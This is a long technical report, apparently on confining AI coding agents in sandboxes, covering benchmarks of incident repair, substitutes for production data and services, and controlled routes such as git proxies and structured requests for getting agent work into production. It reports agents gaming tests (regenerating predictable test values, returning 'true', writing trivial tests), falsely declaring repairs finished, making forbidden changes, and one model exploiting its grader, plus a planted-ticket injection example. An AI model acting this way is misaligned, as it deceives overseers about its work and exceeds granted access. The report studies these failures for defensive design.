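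Network restrictions often blocked agents' connections but rarely made a task impossible. About a quarter of the runs with complete records had at least one blocked connection. The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible, six because they required writing to a protected location and only one because of network restrictions alone. That task required a count from a dataset file available only on a blocked site. In 13 runs the agent submitted the expected number anyway and passed, perhaps because the model had seen the answer in training. For the other tasks, agents could get what they needed from an approved host, although finding it could take time. Most of the additional failures under the strictest policy were runs that ran out of time.

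The losses were also predictable from whether a task's official solution still worked under the strictest policy, which the researchers tested for each task. On the 50 tasks where it worked, the agents' success fell by two points, which is within the noise. On the 32 where it broke but another solution was possible, success fell by almost 16 points. A company can make a similar check by running its own build and tests inside the sandbox before it gives an agent any work. It can then install any missing packages or approve the hosts that the build and tests need.

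## Which tasks need access to live systems?

A successful build in the sandbox means the agent has the packages and permissions it needs to work on the code. The agent may still lack information that exists only in production, such as an error message in a live log.

Software tasks fall into four groups by what they need from production. Some need nothing. Some need information that a person can export once, such as an error message or the structure of a database table. Others need repeated observation, because each finding determines where to look next. The most demanding tasks require the agent to change the live system and see the result before it can choose its next step.

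Working out an answer and putting it into effect often need different access, so the table lists them separately.

| Task | To work out the answer | To put it into effect | What a confined agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Nothing from production | An ordinary release | Everything up to deployment |
| Bug seen only in live logs | Usually one export of the error and the log lines around it | An ordinary release | Everything up to deployment, once it has the right lines |
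| Data migration | One export of the table structure, row counts and odd values | Someone runs the script on the real data | Write the script and test it on made-up records |
| Performance tuning | Repeated measurements under real traffic | A release, then more measurements | Propose a change, then wait for someone to measure it |
| Outage | Repeated observation, and often trial changes | Immediate changes to the live system | Suggest causes and repairs to the people handling it |

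Whether a task needs access to production can depend on its details. A refactoring needs none if the tests cover the behavior that has to stay the same. But to delete an old function that outside customers may still call, the agent needs live traffic data to see whether any of them do.

A bug can also pass every check in the sandbox. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested repair agents on faulty code changes that all passed the service's own unit tests. An agent with only the code and those tests would have no failing test to start from, but with a few lines from the live log it might find the fault quickly.

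An agent writing a data migration may lack only one small fact about the live database. In a simulated task from *TAP* (2026), a study of how to train models to act safely, an agent has to load new supplier catalogs into a garden shop's product table. In 92% of runs, no other table depends on the products. In the other 8%, 57,946 customer reviews belong to the 15,627 products in the catalogs, and a careless load could delete the reviews along with the old product rows. The request is the same in both cases. Someone with read access could check for dependent records with two queries and send the agent the result. That result can go out of date before the migration runs, so the script should repeat the check on the live database.

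Performance tuning is harder from a single export. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the value saved under each key. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test. But it had noticed that the test values were predictable, and its store regenerated them on request instead of saving them, which would be useless with real data. More realistic test data would have exposed the trick. Even a genuine improvement may not carry over to production, because real requests determine which part of a program is slow. Once the agent has sped up that part, another becomes the slowest, and the old measurements no longer show what to speed up next.

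### How far exported logs and metrics go

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents diagnose faults from recorded evidence alone. They ran two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service, on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across groups of machines. For each case, they caused a fault, confirmed that it had appeared, and saved what 12 diagnostic tools returned at that moment, including logs, settings, alerts and source code. Agents could query the recording as if the system were still running, but could not change anything. The recordings were small, at about 3.5 megabytes per case for the shop and 9 for the ticket service.

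The agent had to pick the faulty component and the type of fault from lists. Over 754 cases, the best of eleven models got both right 78% of the time for the shop and 68% for the ticket service. The averages were 59% and 49%. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GLM-5.1 scored 81% and 55% in a simple loop, and 86% and 67% inside Codex with the same limit on tool calls.

On the ticket service, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which were performance faults. In these slowdowns, every component could look healthy, and one slow service made others slow too. The best model diagnosed only 29% of them.

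These scores probably overstate how well a model would do with a real export, because the researchers kept a case only if the recording contained every fact needed for the diagnosis. An engineer who exports logs during a real incident doesn't know which facts those are, so the first export may leave some out. But several of the tested models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

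In about a third of all cases on the shop, GPT-5 named the right fault without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. The researchers examined 100 such investigations by three models and found that in 73 the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. If the agent is confined, someone else has to make the repair, and that person would still have to find the faulty setting.

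How much evidence to export depends partly on the model. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, recorded 302 incidents in the same online shop and gave each method either the logs alone or the logs with other evidence. A simple statistical classifier found the faulty service in 18% of incidents from logs alone and in 69% with all the evidence. A Qwen model that could retrieve reference material found it in 93% from logs alone and in 99% with all the evidence, so the logs held most of what this stronger model needed to locate these faults.

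### From a diagnosis to a repair

Finding the fault was easier than repairing it. With all the evidence, the same Qwen model proposed a valid repair for only 48% of incidents, and the best model reached 60%. Among the strongest set-ups, Qi and colleagues found that 40 to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid repair. One typical mistake was to restart a service that could not look up another service's address, even though a restart does not fix the address fault.

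When the researchers applied the Qwen model's valid plans to a running system, practically all of them worked, restoring service in 146 of the 302 incidents (48%). They didn't try the plans they had judged invalid, some of which might also have worked. Still, a person carrying out a confined agent's plans would probably see many fail and have to report back.

An agent with access can see when its repair has failed. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It has 90 problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live services running. In each problem, the researchers break something in a running test system, and the agent can read the system's logs and metrics and change its state. The agent submits a diagnosis, then attempts a repair without learning whether the diagnosis was correct. In half of the runs, the researchers added distractions,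 such as brief network delays unrelated to the fault.

Depending on the agent, the diagnosis was correct in 38 to 73% of runs, and the repair worked in 40 to 79%. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Agent and model | Distractions | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of all repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
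| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 89% | 62% | 30% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 77% | 44% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 68% | 22% | 32% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 70% | 25% | 36% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 84% | 54% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 86% | 60% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 76% | 35% | 16% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 78% | 39% | 26% |

Repairs succeeded in 68 to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62% after a wrong one. Part of this difference is probably because problems that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair.

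Clark and colleagues saw that a repair sometimes succeeded after a wrong diagnosis because the agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy that happened to work. An agent without access to production can do this too, by recommending the remedy to a person.

In other cases the agent made a change, saw that the failure persisted, and formed a new theory. Suppose requests to a service are failing and the agent blames an overloaded database. It gives the database more memory, but just as many requests fail. This is evidence against its theory, so it checks the network settings and finds that the service is listening on the wrong port. Stratus, which is built for SRE work, can undo a failed change before trying another. Without distractions, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

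A confined agent cannot run this loop, so someone else would have to make each change, watch the result and report it. The share in the table's last column is a rough upper limit on what the agent would lose without that help, because some of those repairs were lucky first attempts. For every agent, the share was higher with distractions, which are also normal in production.

The agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first repair attempt. If an agent had no access to the live system, a person would have to run each of these commands for it or export in advance all the data they would return.

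### Repairs with narrow permissions

SREGym lets agents run almost any command on the test system, but a company would be more likely to give an agent only the permissions its job requires. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under such limits and checked whether each repair was safe as well as whether it worked.

The researchers made 20 tasks by planting faults in three running applications. Thirteen were in a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, six in the business software ERPNext and one in the online shop Saleor. Simulated users kept each application busy. In some tasks the database accepted too few connections, and in others a maintenance job ran at the wrong time or a queue ran out of memory. Twelve tasks combined two or three faults.

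The agent could read metrics and logs but not alter them. The researchers gave it one of three levels of access, depending on the task:

- At the narrowest level, it could use only specific tools for diagnosis and repair.
- At the middle level, it could also run commands inside selected parts of the application, mostly without being able to change files there.
- At the widest level, it could edit the source code of one service and rebuild it.

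The researchers call the narrowest level "confined", but even there the agent had read access and limited write access to the running application.

Each agent had an hour to make its repair and declare it finished. An automatic check then measured errors, delays and the amount of successful traffic over three minutes. A separate safety check restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to test whether the repair lasted. It also checked whether the agent had left protected data intact and changed only what the task permitted. An agent passed only if it satisfied both checks.

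Ten models tried every task three times at each of their reasoning settings, for a total of 3,000 trials. The best configuration passed 64.3%, although the paper also gives 65% and 60.0% for its top result. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the weakest model passed 26%. Among the eight models with five settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

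The safety check lowered the success rate from about 71% to 38%. According to the paper's breakdown by check, the service recovered in 2,129 of the 3,000 trials, but 990 of those failed the safety check. A company that watched only its error rates would have counted those 990 as successes.

The next table shows why trials failed, out of 1,948 failures. The breakdown by check implies 1,861 failures, so the counts are approximate. A trial can appear in more than one row.

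| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent left a fault, or the damage from it, in place | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
| The agent changed something it was not permitted to change | 448 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

Of the 439 forbidden changes for which Fu and colleagues had a detailed record, 261 affected a part of the system other than the one with the fault, and 51 altered protected settings of the database server. In another 57, the agent adjusted the correct setting but went beyond the permitted range. The agents could not see the safety check's rules, so they were not necessarily disobeying them, but the changes do show that the tools allowed more than the task did. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 exploited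 a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the component that graded it.

Agents often failed even after making the right changes. In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. About half of the rest failed only because the service was still unhealthy, sometimes because a queue of delayed work had not yet cleared or the fault had left duplicate records behind. In most of the others, the agent failed the safety check, often because it had spoiled its own repair. In 145 trials it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time, and in 38 it fixed the number of database connections and then raised it too far. Agents passed 70% of the time when they made no further changes after completing the reference solution, and 53% of the time when they did.

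An agent without access to production that hands over the same fix can't break it afterwards. It also can't see if a queue is still full, so the person who applies the fix has to monitor the queue.

A quick look at a live system can also mislead. In a separate test, the researchers changed a task so that the fault returned about once a second. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each time, it had successfully written to the database during a brief moment when the database worked.

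The 64.3% pass rate in *Incident-Arena* does not measure how much access helps, because the level of access varied between tasks, along with the application and the kind of fault. For example, only tasks with a fault in the code could let the agent rebuild a service. No agent tried the same fault with different levels of access, and none worked only from exported evidence.

### Impossible, or only slower?

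If a person makes the live changes for a confined agent, most of the tasks in the first table are still possible but slower. A bug in the live logs may take one round trip between the agent and the person, a migration may take several, and tuning takes one for each measurement.

Sometimes even the diagnosis requires a change to production. If the existing logs don't record the value that triggers a bug, someone has to add a line that logs it, deploy the new version and wait for the bug to happen again. A confined agent can still write that line and open the pull request, but it may wait days to see the logged value.

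A confined agent can't complete a task, even with an engineer's help, if the deadline is shorter than the time the engineer needs to answer a request. The faults in *SRE-Marathon* each lasted four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed them. If an engineer took ten minutes to read a request, run a query and reply, most of these faults would be over before the agent had its first answer. Real outages often last longer, but every minute of delay affects users. In an outage, a confined agent is therefore most useful as an assistant to an engineer already working on the live system.

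A task can also be impossible because the necessary facts are not allowed to leave production. If a program crashes on one patient's record, and the hospital's rules forbid anyone to copy the record or describe what is unusual about it, the agent can only guess at the cause, even with a stronger model or faster engineers.

### When access alone is not enough

The agents in *SRE-Marathon* could read logs and metrics, restart services, roll back releases, and edit and deploy code, but none of the ten methods tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The researchers introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and started the agent every two minutes to group related alerts, find the cause and repair it. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults.

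A fixed set of rules with no language model scored 33.5, better than Codex or Claude Code. The winning method also used rules to group the alerts and called a model only once per round. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two settings that didn't help and a patch that the system rejected. By the time it rolled back the release, the fault had only two minutes left, too late for the repair to count.

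Tian and colleagues made the test deliberately severe, with more faults than a normal hour of operation would bring. They also used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of less than $8 per run. Stronger models would probably do better, but a lack of permissions doesn't explain the failed repairs, since the agents had the tools to make them.

Access also doesn't help an agent that looks in the wrong place. In one SREGym problem, a simulated disk fault caused some data reads to fail. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk.

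Database work offers the clearest comparison between agents and people. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 problems in running PostgreSQL databases. Across 848 runs, the agents diagnosed 32.7% of the problems, fixed 19.6%, and fixed 12.4% without breaking a safety rule. The best automated system made a safe repair 17.9% of the time, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators. Nearly all of the problems therefore had a safe solution that an expert could find.

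Such work is still hard for newer models. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2026) tested agents on 454 database faults and scored both the repair and the written diagnosis. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most scored below 45. These figures can't be compared with those from *DBA-Bench*, because the researchers selected difficult cases and the scores aren't success rates. If human experts still have anything like the lead they had in *DBA-Bench*, a company loses little by leaving these repairs to its DBAs. The agent can still help by reading the exported logs and drafting a script for the DBAs to check.

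## What can stand in for production inside the sandbox?

A confined agent can check more of its own work if the sandbox contains something that behaves like production. A team can make up data, copy a database, imitate outside services, start a temporary copy of the whole application, or export logs and metrics from the live system. Each fault the agent finds this way saves a round trip. But a substitute can also produce wrong results, and the agent often can't tell.

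### Invented and masked data

The easiest substitute is made-up data. A developer, or the agent itself, reads the database's table definitions and writes rows that fit them. The agent can then check that a migration script runs, fills every new column and does no harm if run twice. However, the rows contain only the oddities their author thought of. If every invented customer has a surname, a script that crashes on an empty surname will pass.

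A program can generate more varied mock data than most people would bother to write. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for several plausible values for one field at a time, such as low temperatures of 21, 32, 60 and 82 degrees, and then combines the fields into complete records. For databases, it infers from each query what the returned rows could look like. The odd combinations are still guesses, because the system works only from the specification, without access to the real table.

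Masked data is real data in which someone outside the sandbox has replaced only the sensitive values, such as names and card numbers. This preserves the number of rows, the links between tables and many strange values, but it can also remove the value that causes the fault. Suppose an import crashes on the apostrophe in "O'Brien". If the masking turns every surname into "Customer" and a number, the import works in the sandbox. Masking can also miss sensitive values, such as a phone number that a support engineer typed into a notes field.

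### Copies of a database

Copying a large database in full takes a lot of time and storage, especially if the agent needs a fresh copy for every attempt. Some databases avoid this by creating a branch, which at first shares all its data with the original and stores only what changes afterwards. The database company Neon keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days, and can create a branch from any point in that history. Replit, a service for building apps, uses this to preview an old version of an app with the data it had at the time. Anything the preview writes stays in the branch.

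An agent can try a change on a branch with a realistic amount of data and discard the change if it fails. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent adds a loyalty tier to each customer's record and finds that its thresholds put almost everyone in the lowest tier. The agent then goes back to the branch from before it filled in the tiers and tries new thresholds.

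Branches can also replace some of the repeated observation of production needed to diagnose a fault. Suppose one of 1,000 recorded transactions corrupted an order. The agent branches from a copy known to be good, replays the first 500 transactions and checks the order. If it is already corrupt, the agent makes a new branch and replays only the first 250. By continuing to halve the range, it can find the transaction that corrupted the order in about ten branches. It needs only the starting copy and the transaction log from production.

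Agents seem to work this way often. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. But Ang and colleagues tested several databases and found none that could run all five of their kinds of agent work at scale. Neon read and wrote data at almost normal speed, but it took 25 times as long as its rival Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes piled up. An agent that tunes a query on such a branch could waste its effort on a delay that doesn't exist in production. The tests had no other users, so they don't show how a branch performs when many agents share the database.

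A database branch protects the live data from damage but not from being read. If the branch contains real customers' records, the agent has read access to production data and is no longer confined, so the team has to mask the branch before the agent gets it. A masked copy that keeps updating from the live database, like the one Ramp gives its agent, is still a form of read access.

### Imitations of outside services

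Many applications depend on services that other companies run, such as payment processing. A team can't copy such a service because it doesn't have the code or the data, but it can write a mock, a small program that answers requests in the service's place.

Developers who write mocks by hand tend to include only ordinary, successful responses. Asif and colleagues give the example of an application that rents out beach equipment and refuses a rental if the forecast includes a storm or strong winds. A final safety check then crashes the program if the forecast includes anything other than sun or cloud. A forecast of dangerous surf on a calm, sunny day passes the first check and causes a crash at the second. A mock that returns only ordinary weather will never reveal this bug. MockMaster repeats the same test with many different responses, including timeouts and server errors. It exposed 119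 distinct internal errors across ten test applications, at an average cost of less than $0.20 per application. In one application, it found 22 distinct failures, compared with 7 found by the usual methods.

Some of those failures may never happen, because they depend on answers that the specification allows but the real service doesn't currently give. Asif and colleagues want to test such answers anyway, since a later version might give them. An agent with limited time could reasonably fix the other failures first.

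Another way to build a mock is to record real exchanges with the service and replay them, but this fails when a test needs an answer that nobody recorded. In one demonstration shop, for example, the payment service declines charges above $100. If the recording contains only approvals, a replay also approves a charge of $100.01. Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tried to solve this by having a language model answer each request as it arrives. On 110 scenarios from three demonstration systems, the model returned the right values 93% of the time when it could read the service's source code, while replay did so at most 1% of the time. The comparison favors the model, because Zhang chose scenarios that recordings tend to lack, and the recordings for two of the systems didn't include the content of any answers. But a more sophisticated replay method that had real answers to use still reached only 7%.

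The 93% applies mainly to a company's own services. Without the source code, which an outside vendor rarely shares, the model was right only 18% of the time. When Zhang reran 90 of the failed scenarios with two stronger models, together they fixed only 11. A single example of a real answer helped more, raising the share of scenarios in which every answer had the right structure from 33% to 77%.

StrongDM makes software for managing employees' access to other systems. Its *Digital Twin Universe* describes imitations of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack and three Google services. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (Willison, 2026) reports that coding agents wrote each imitation from the service's full public documentation. The team aimed for full compatibility with the popular client libraries that developers use to connect to the real service, and compared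 each imitation with the real service until it stopped finding differences. Simulated employees now sign up through the imitation of Okta and ask for access to other systems, and StrongDM can run thousands of such scenarios an hour.

StrongDM counts the absence of rate limits and abuse detection among the advantages of testing against imitation services. This makes testing faster but less like production. If the software sends far too many requests to Slack, the imitation may answer them all, while the real Slack would start refusing them.

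StrongDM relies unusually heavily on these tests because nobody there reviews the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* recounts that StrongDM's agents once wrote code that simply returned "true", which passed the tests but did nothing useful. StrongDM responded by hiding its test scenarios from the coding agents and having a model judge what fraction of runs would satisfy a user. Stanford Law School objects that the judging model may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. The objection also applies to the imitations, because an agent that misreads Okta's documentation can build the same mistake into both the imitation and the software, and the test will pass.

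Comparing an imitation with the real service can catch this kind of mistake. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services and compared them with responses captured from real accounts. They fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks in the real interfaces. A confined agent can capture such responses itself only if the sandbox lets it reach a test account. Somebody also has to repeat the comparison when the service changes.

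### A temporary copy of the whole application

A copy of the database leaves out much of what an application does. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Data Environments* that a single web request can start background jobs, write files and call other services as well as change the database. To test these effects together, the agent needs the whole application running in the sandbox. Stripe's devboxes provide this for the services under development, and the applications in *Incident-Arena* were temporary copies with simulated users. According to Workman, every session of Ramp's Inspect agent gets its own database, message queue and web browser. Ramp rebuilds the starting image every 30 minutes, so a session can begin within seconds on nearly current code.

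OpenAI went further with an internal product written entirely by Codex. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) explains that Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change and operate it through a browser. Each copy has its own logs, metrics and traces (records of how a request moves through the system), which OpenAI deletes when the task is finished. An engineer can therefore ask Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, or to make sure no step in four important user journeys takes more than two seconds. Codex measures the copy, edits the code, restarts and measures again. It can also record a video of a bug, fix the bug and record a second video of the result.

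A copy of the production environment lets the agent make changes and observe their effects, which it can't do on production. If a trial goes wrong, tools such as StateFork, from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026), can restore the environment to a saved state so that the agent can try another fix from the same starting point. But measurements taken on the copy may not match production. For example, a service that starts in 800 milliseconds on an idle machine may take much longer on a busy one.

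Exported logs describe what happened to real users, but the agent can't experiment on them as it can on a copy of the system. Zhang notes that production traces also normally record only the address and status of each request, not the content of the response. Logs and a copy work best together. If the logs show that checkout fails for orders with more than 100 items, the agent can place such an order in its copy, find the fault and test a fix.

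### What it costs to build the environment

OpenAI's team started from an empty repository, so it could design the application to run in many separate copies. Early progress was still slower than expected, which Lopopolo blames on an environment that lacked the tools and structure Codex needed. Three engineers, later seven, spent five months on the project, and Codex produced about 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but warns against expecting similar autonomy elsewhere without a similar investment. An old system with undocumented settings and dozens of outside connections would probably need a larger investment.

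StrongDM suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens has room for improvement. This figure covers all of its agents' work, so the cost of the imitations alone is unknown. Willison put the total at $20,000 per engineer per month and found the approach much less interesting at that price.

Agents can do some of the building themselves. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 489 tasks from public software projects. In separate trials, an agent had to set up a working environment, fix the problem or write tests for the fix, with the other parts already done. In the full trial, it got only the code and a description of the problem, and had three hours to do all three parts. The fifth column of the table is the product of the three separate success rates, which is the full-trial rate to expect if success at one part had no bearing on the others.

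| Model | Environment | Fix | Tests | All three, if independent | All three, in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 40% | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 38% | 61% | 17% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 40% | 42% | 12% | 11% |

The other three models scored 2 to 7% in the full trial. Most of the drop comes from having to succeed three times, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 did clearly worse than that requirement alone would predict. The grading was also strict, because a task counted as solved only if the judge, another model, gave full marks both when it ran the work and when it reviewed the code. Many of the attempts that fell short were partly correct.

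Agents had more trouble writing tests than setting up the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score for an environment that worked when run rose from 85% in the separate trial to 98% in the full one, because later steps exposed mistakes and the agent went back to fix them. But agents often wrote trivial tests that their own code was sure to pass, apparently to finish sooner. Even imperfect tests helped, though. The environments and fixes got worse when the researchers dropped test-writing from the full trial.

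Newer models would probably do better, but the environments in *SWE-Cycle* consist of software packages and a program that runs tests, with no realistic data or outside services. An agent that sets one up has done only the first part of building a substitute for production.

### Predicting the result instead of running the code

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models instead of building an environment to run the code. The agent reads and edits real files, but when it tries to run the program, one model predicts what the program would print. The other predicts whether the finished fix would pass the official tests. The researchers trained both models on records of agents working in real environments.

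On SWE-bench Verified, an agent solved 68.4% of tasks with real execution and 60.2% with the best predictor in place of execution. The best model for giving the final verdict on a fix agreed with the real tests 77% of the time, and about 22 of every 100 fixes it approved would have failed those tests.

Both predictors could also see the correct fix, which the researchers hid from the agent. Nobody has a correct fix for a new bug, so predictions would probably be less accurate in ordinary use. An agent that believes a false test result may even be worse off than one with no result. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex did almost as well when they couldn't run code at all, though the two studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

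The method works better for training, where known fixes are plentiful. A model trained on 5,700 attempts with predicted results solved 52.2% of tasks, compared with 51.4% for one trained on real execution results. But when the verdict model answered without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the verdict model mistook for correct ones.

A prediction can show only what the predictor could work out from the code and its training. If an installed package behaves differently from its documentation, the predicted run may succeed where a real run fails. Predicted timings are also guesses, because the code hasn't run.

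### Why a copy can pass where production fails

Suppose an agent adds a page that lists a customer's past orders and lets the customer cancel one. The page works in the sandbox. In production it could still fail in several ways:

- **Scale:** The copy holds 1,000 orders and production holds 50 million, so a query that seemed instant takes a minute.
- **Unusual data:** Some old orders date from before the company recorded currencies, and the page crashes on them.
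- **Timing:** A customer cancels an order at the same moment as a support engineer, and the company refunds it twice.
- **Permissions:** The agent tested with an administrator's account, but the live application isn't allowed to read the archive of old orders.
- **Real users:** Customers start cancelling and reordering to get a newer discount, which nobody had thought of.

A team can reproduce much of this if it is willing to pay.

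| Difference | What reproduces it in the sandbox | What may still appear only after release |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A full-size copy of the data and machines that generate traffic | Slowdowns under a mix of requests that nobody predicted |
| Unusual data | A masked copy of real records | Values that the masking removed, and new kinds of record |
| Timing | Many runs with added delays and simultaneous requests | Rare coincidences |
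| Permissions | The same roles and rules as production, with test keys | Expired live keys, or settings that someone changed by hand |
| Real users | Recorded traffic and simulated users | How people react to something new |

Permissions are usually the easiest to reproduce, because the rules are small files that a team can copy, but teams still leave them out. Li and colleagues criticise earlier imitations of workplace software for omitting features such as permission inheritance, in which a file takes on the access rules of its folder. An agent that tests against such an imitation could share a confidential file with the wrong people and see no sign of a problem.

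Rare timing faults are much harder to catch. If a fault affects one request in a million, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a service that handles five million requests a day will hit it about five times. Tools that make tests more reliable can hide such faults. MockMaster eliminates flaky tests by running everything locally and in a fixed order, but a test that fails occasionally is sometimes the only sign that two operations can interfere with each other.

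A sandbox can't reproduce how users will react to a new feature. Recorded traffic comes from people using the old version, and simulated users do what their designers expect. After release, a team has to watch for the problems these substitutes miss. In a post about its spreadsheet product, Ramp Sheets, Ramp describes a thousand AI-generated monitors, one for every 75 lines of code, that check the live system for problems. Agents sort the alerts and propose fixes, and an engineer reviews each fix before it is merged.

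## How does an agent's work get from the sandbox into production?

A sandbox limits the agent's actions but not the effects of its output after a team accepts it, so the checks before production matter as much as the sandbox.

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice. The shop sends each charge to an outside payment service and waits five seconds for a response. If none arrives, it sends the charge again under a new reference number. Sometimes the first charge went through and only the response was late, but because the number is new, the service processes the repeat as a separate purchase. A support engineer pastes the log lines into a ticket, and a confined agent reproduces the fault with a mock payment service that takes six seconds to respond.

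The repair has three parts:

- A code patch makes the shop keep the same reference number when it repeats a charge, so that the payment service can recognise the repeat.
- A script goes through past orders, marks the duplicate charges and queues the refunds.
- A changed setting raises the waiting time from five seconds to 30, so that the shop repeats fewer charges.

### Six routes for the code patch

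The table runs from the most manual route to the least.

| Route | Who holds the write credentials | Checks before the patch takes effect | What returns to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text copied by hand | The person who pastes it | Whatever that person and the team normally do | Only what the person reports |
| Patch file | The person who applies it | Whether the patch still fits the code, then the team's normal checks | Only what the person reports |
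| Pushed branch | A proxy outside the sandbox | The destination, then a person reads the changes | Whether the push worked, and any comments |
| Draft pull request | A proxy or a separate job | CI and a reviewer | CI results and review comments, if the team connects them |
| Structured request | A separate job that starts after the agent stops | The form, number and content of the requests, then CI and a reviewer | Confirmation that a program recorded the request |
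| Automatic merge and gradual release | The programs that merge and deploy | CI, fixed rules, and measurements on a small share of users | Measurements or alerts, if the team sends them |

A programmer can copy changes by hand from any sandbox, even one with no network, but can easily miss something. If the patch changes two files and the programmer pastes only one of the changes, the shop may create a lasting reference number and never save it. A patch file avoids this. It lists every added and removed line with some of the surrounding code, and the version-control program git either applies the whole file or rejects it because the code has since changed.

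### A pushed branch and the git proxy

An agent can save the person this step by pushing a branch, a separate line of changes in the shared repository. To do so, it has to log in to GitHub, and the token it uses can often push to other branches too, perhaps including the main one, which many teams deploy automatically.

This is why Claude Code on the web, the cloud version of Anthropic's agent, keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the sandbox. When the agent pushes the double-charge patch, git logs in to the proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose. Anthropic says the proxy verifies this credential and checks that the push is going to the right repository and branch before it attaches the real token and passes the push on to GitHub. If planted text in a ticket causes the agent to push to the main branch instead, the proxy blocks the push, and the agent can't bypass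 the proxy because it doesn't have the token.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* adds that the proxy works independently of the sandbox's network setting, so an agent with no other network access can still deliver its branch. Requests to GitHub's API reach only the repositories attached to the session. The one-branch limit applies to pushes, but pull-request operations "work normally", so a team that wants a person to approve every merge should also enforce that in GitHub's settings.

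The proxy checks where the code goes but not what it does, so a patch that charged every customer three times would still pass. The user then reviews the changes, comments on particular lines and creates the pull request. Anthropic keeps the session open after the push, so the agent can act on the comments in the same conversation. If the user takes too long, the virtual machine shuts down. Reopening the session restores the conversation but not any commands that were still running.

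### A draft pull request

A draft pull request is one its author has marked as unfinished. CI can test it and people can comment on it, but GitHub won't merge it until someone marks it as ready. For the double-charge patch, CI would run the agent's new test and all the shop's older ones on a machine the agent doesn't control.

Check results and review comments can go straight back to the agent. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes an auto-fix option that alerts Claude when a check fails or a reviewer leaves a comment. Claude pushes a fix if it is clear, and asks the user if the comment is ambiguous or would change the design. The option doesn't cover merge conflicts, because GitHub sends no notice when someone else's merge creates a conflict with the agent's branch. Teams may also want to cap the number of attempts, as Stripe does by giving its minions one repair after a failed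 CI run.

An agent with no connection to production could still change it by replying to reviewers. Some teams use tools such as Atlantis or Terraform Cloud, which can change live infrastructure when someone writes a certain comment on a pull request. Claude's replies appear under the user's own GitHub account, and Anthropic warns that they can trigger such tools. It suggests turning auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can deploy something.

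### A structured request that another program carries out

When an agent pushes a branch, the write takes effect while the agent is still running. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, delays every write until the agent has stopped. The agent can only request changes, and other programs decide whether to make them. In *Under the hood*, GitHub says it designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has.

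For the double-charge patch, a run would go like this:

1. A programmer writes the agent's instructions in a text file, with a list of the outputs it may request, such as one pull request and one issue (GitHub's name for a ticket). A compiler turns the file into a series of jobs for GitHub Actions, the company's automation service.
2. The agent starts in a container, with permission to read the repository but not to change it. It edits its own copy of the code and runs the tests. Even the key for the language model stays outside, in a proxy.
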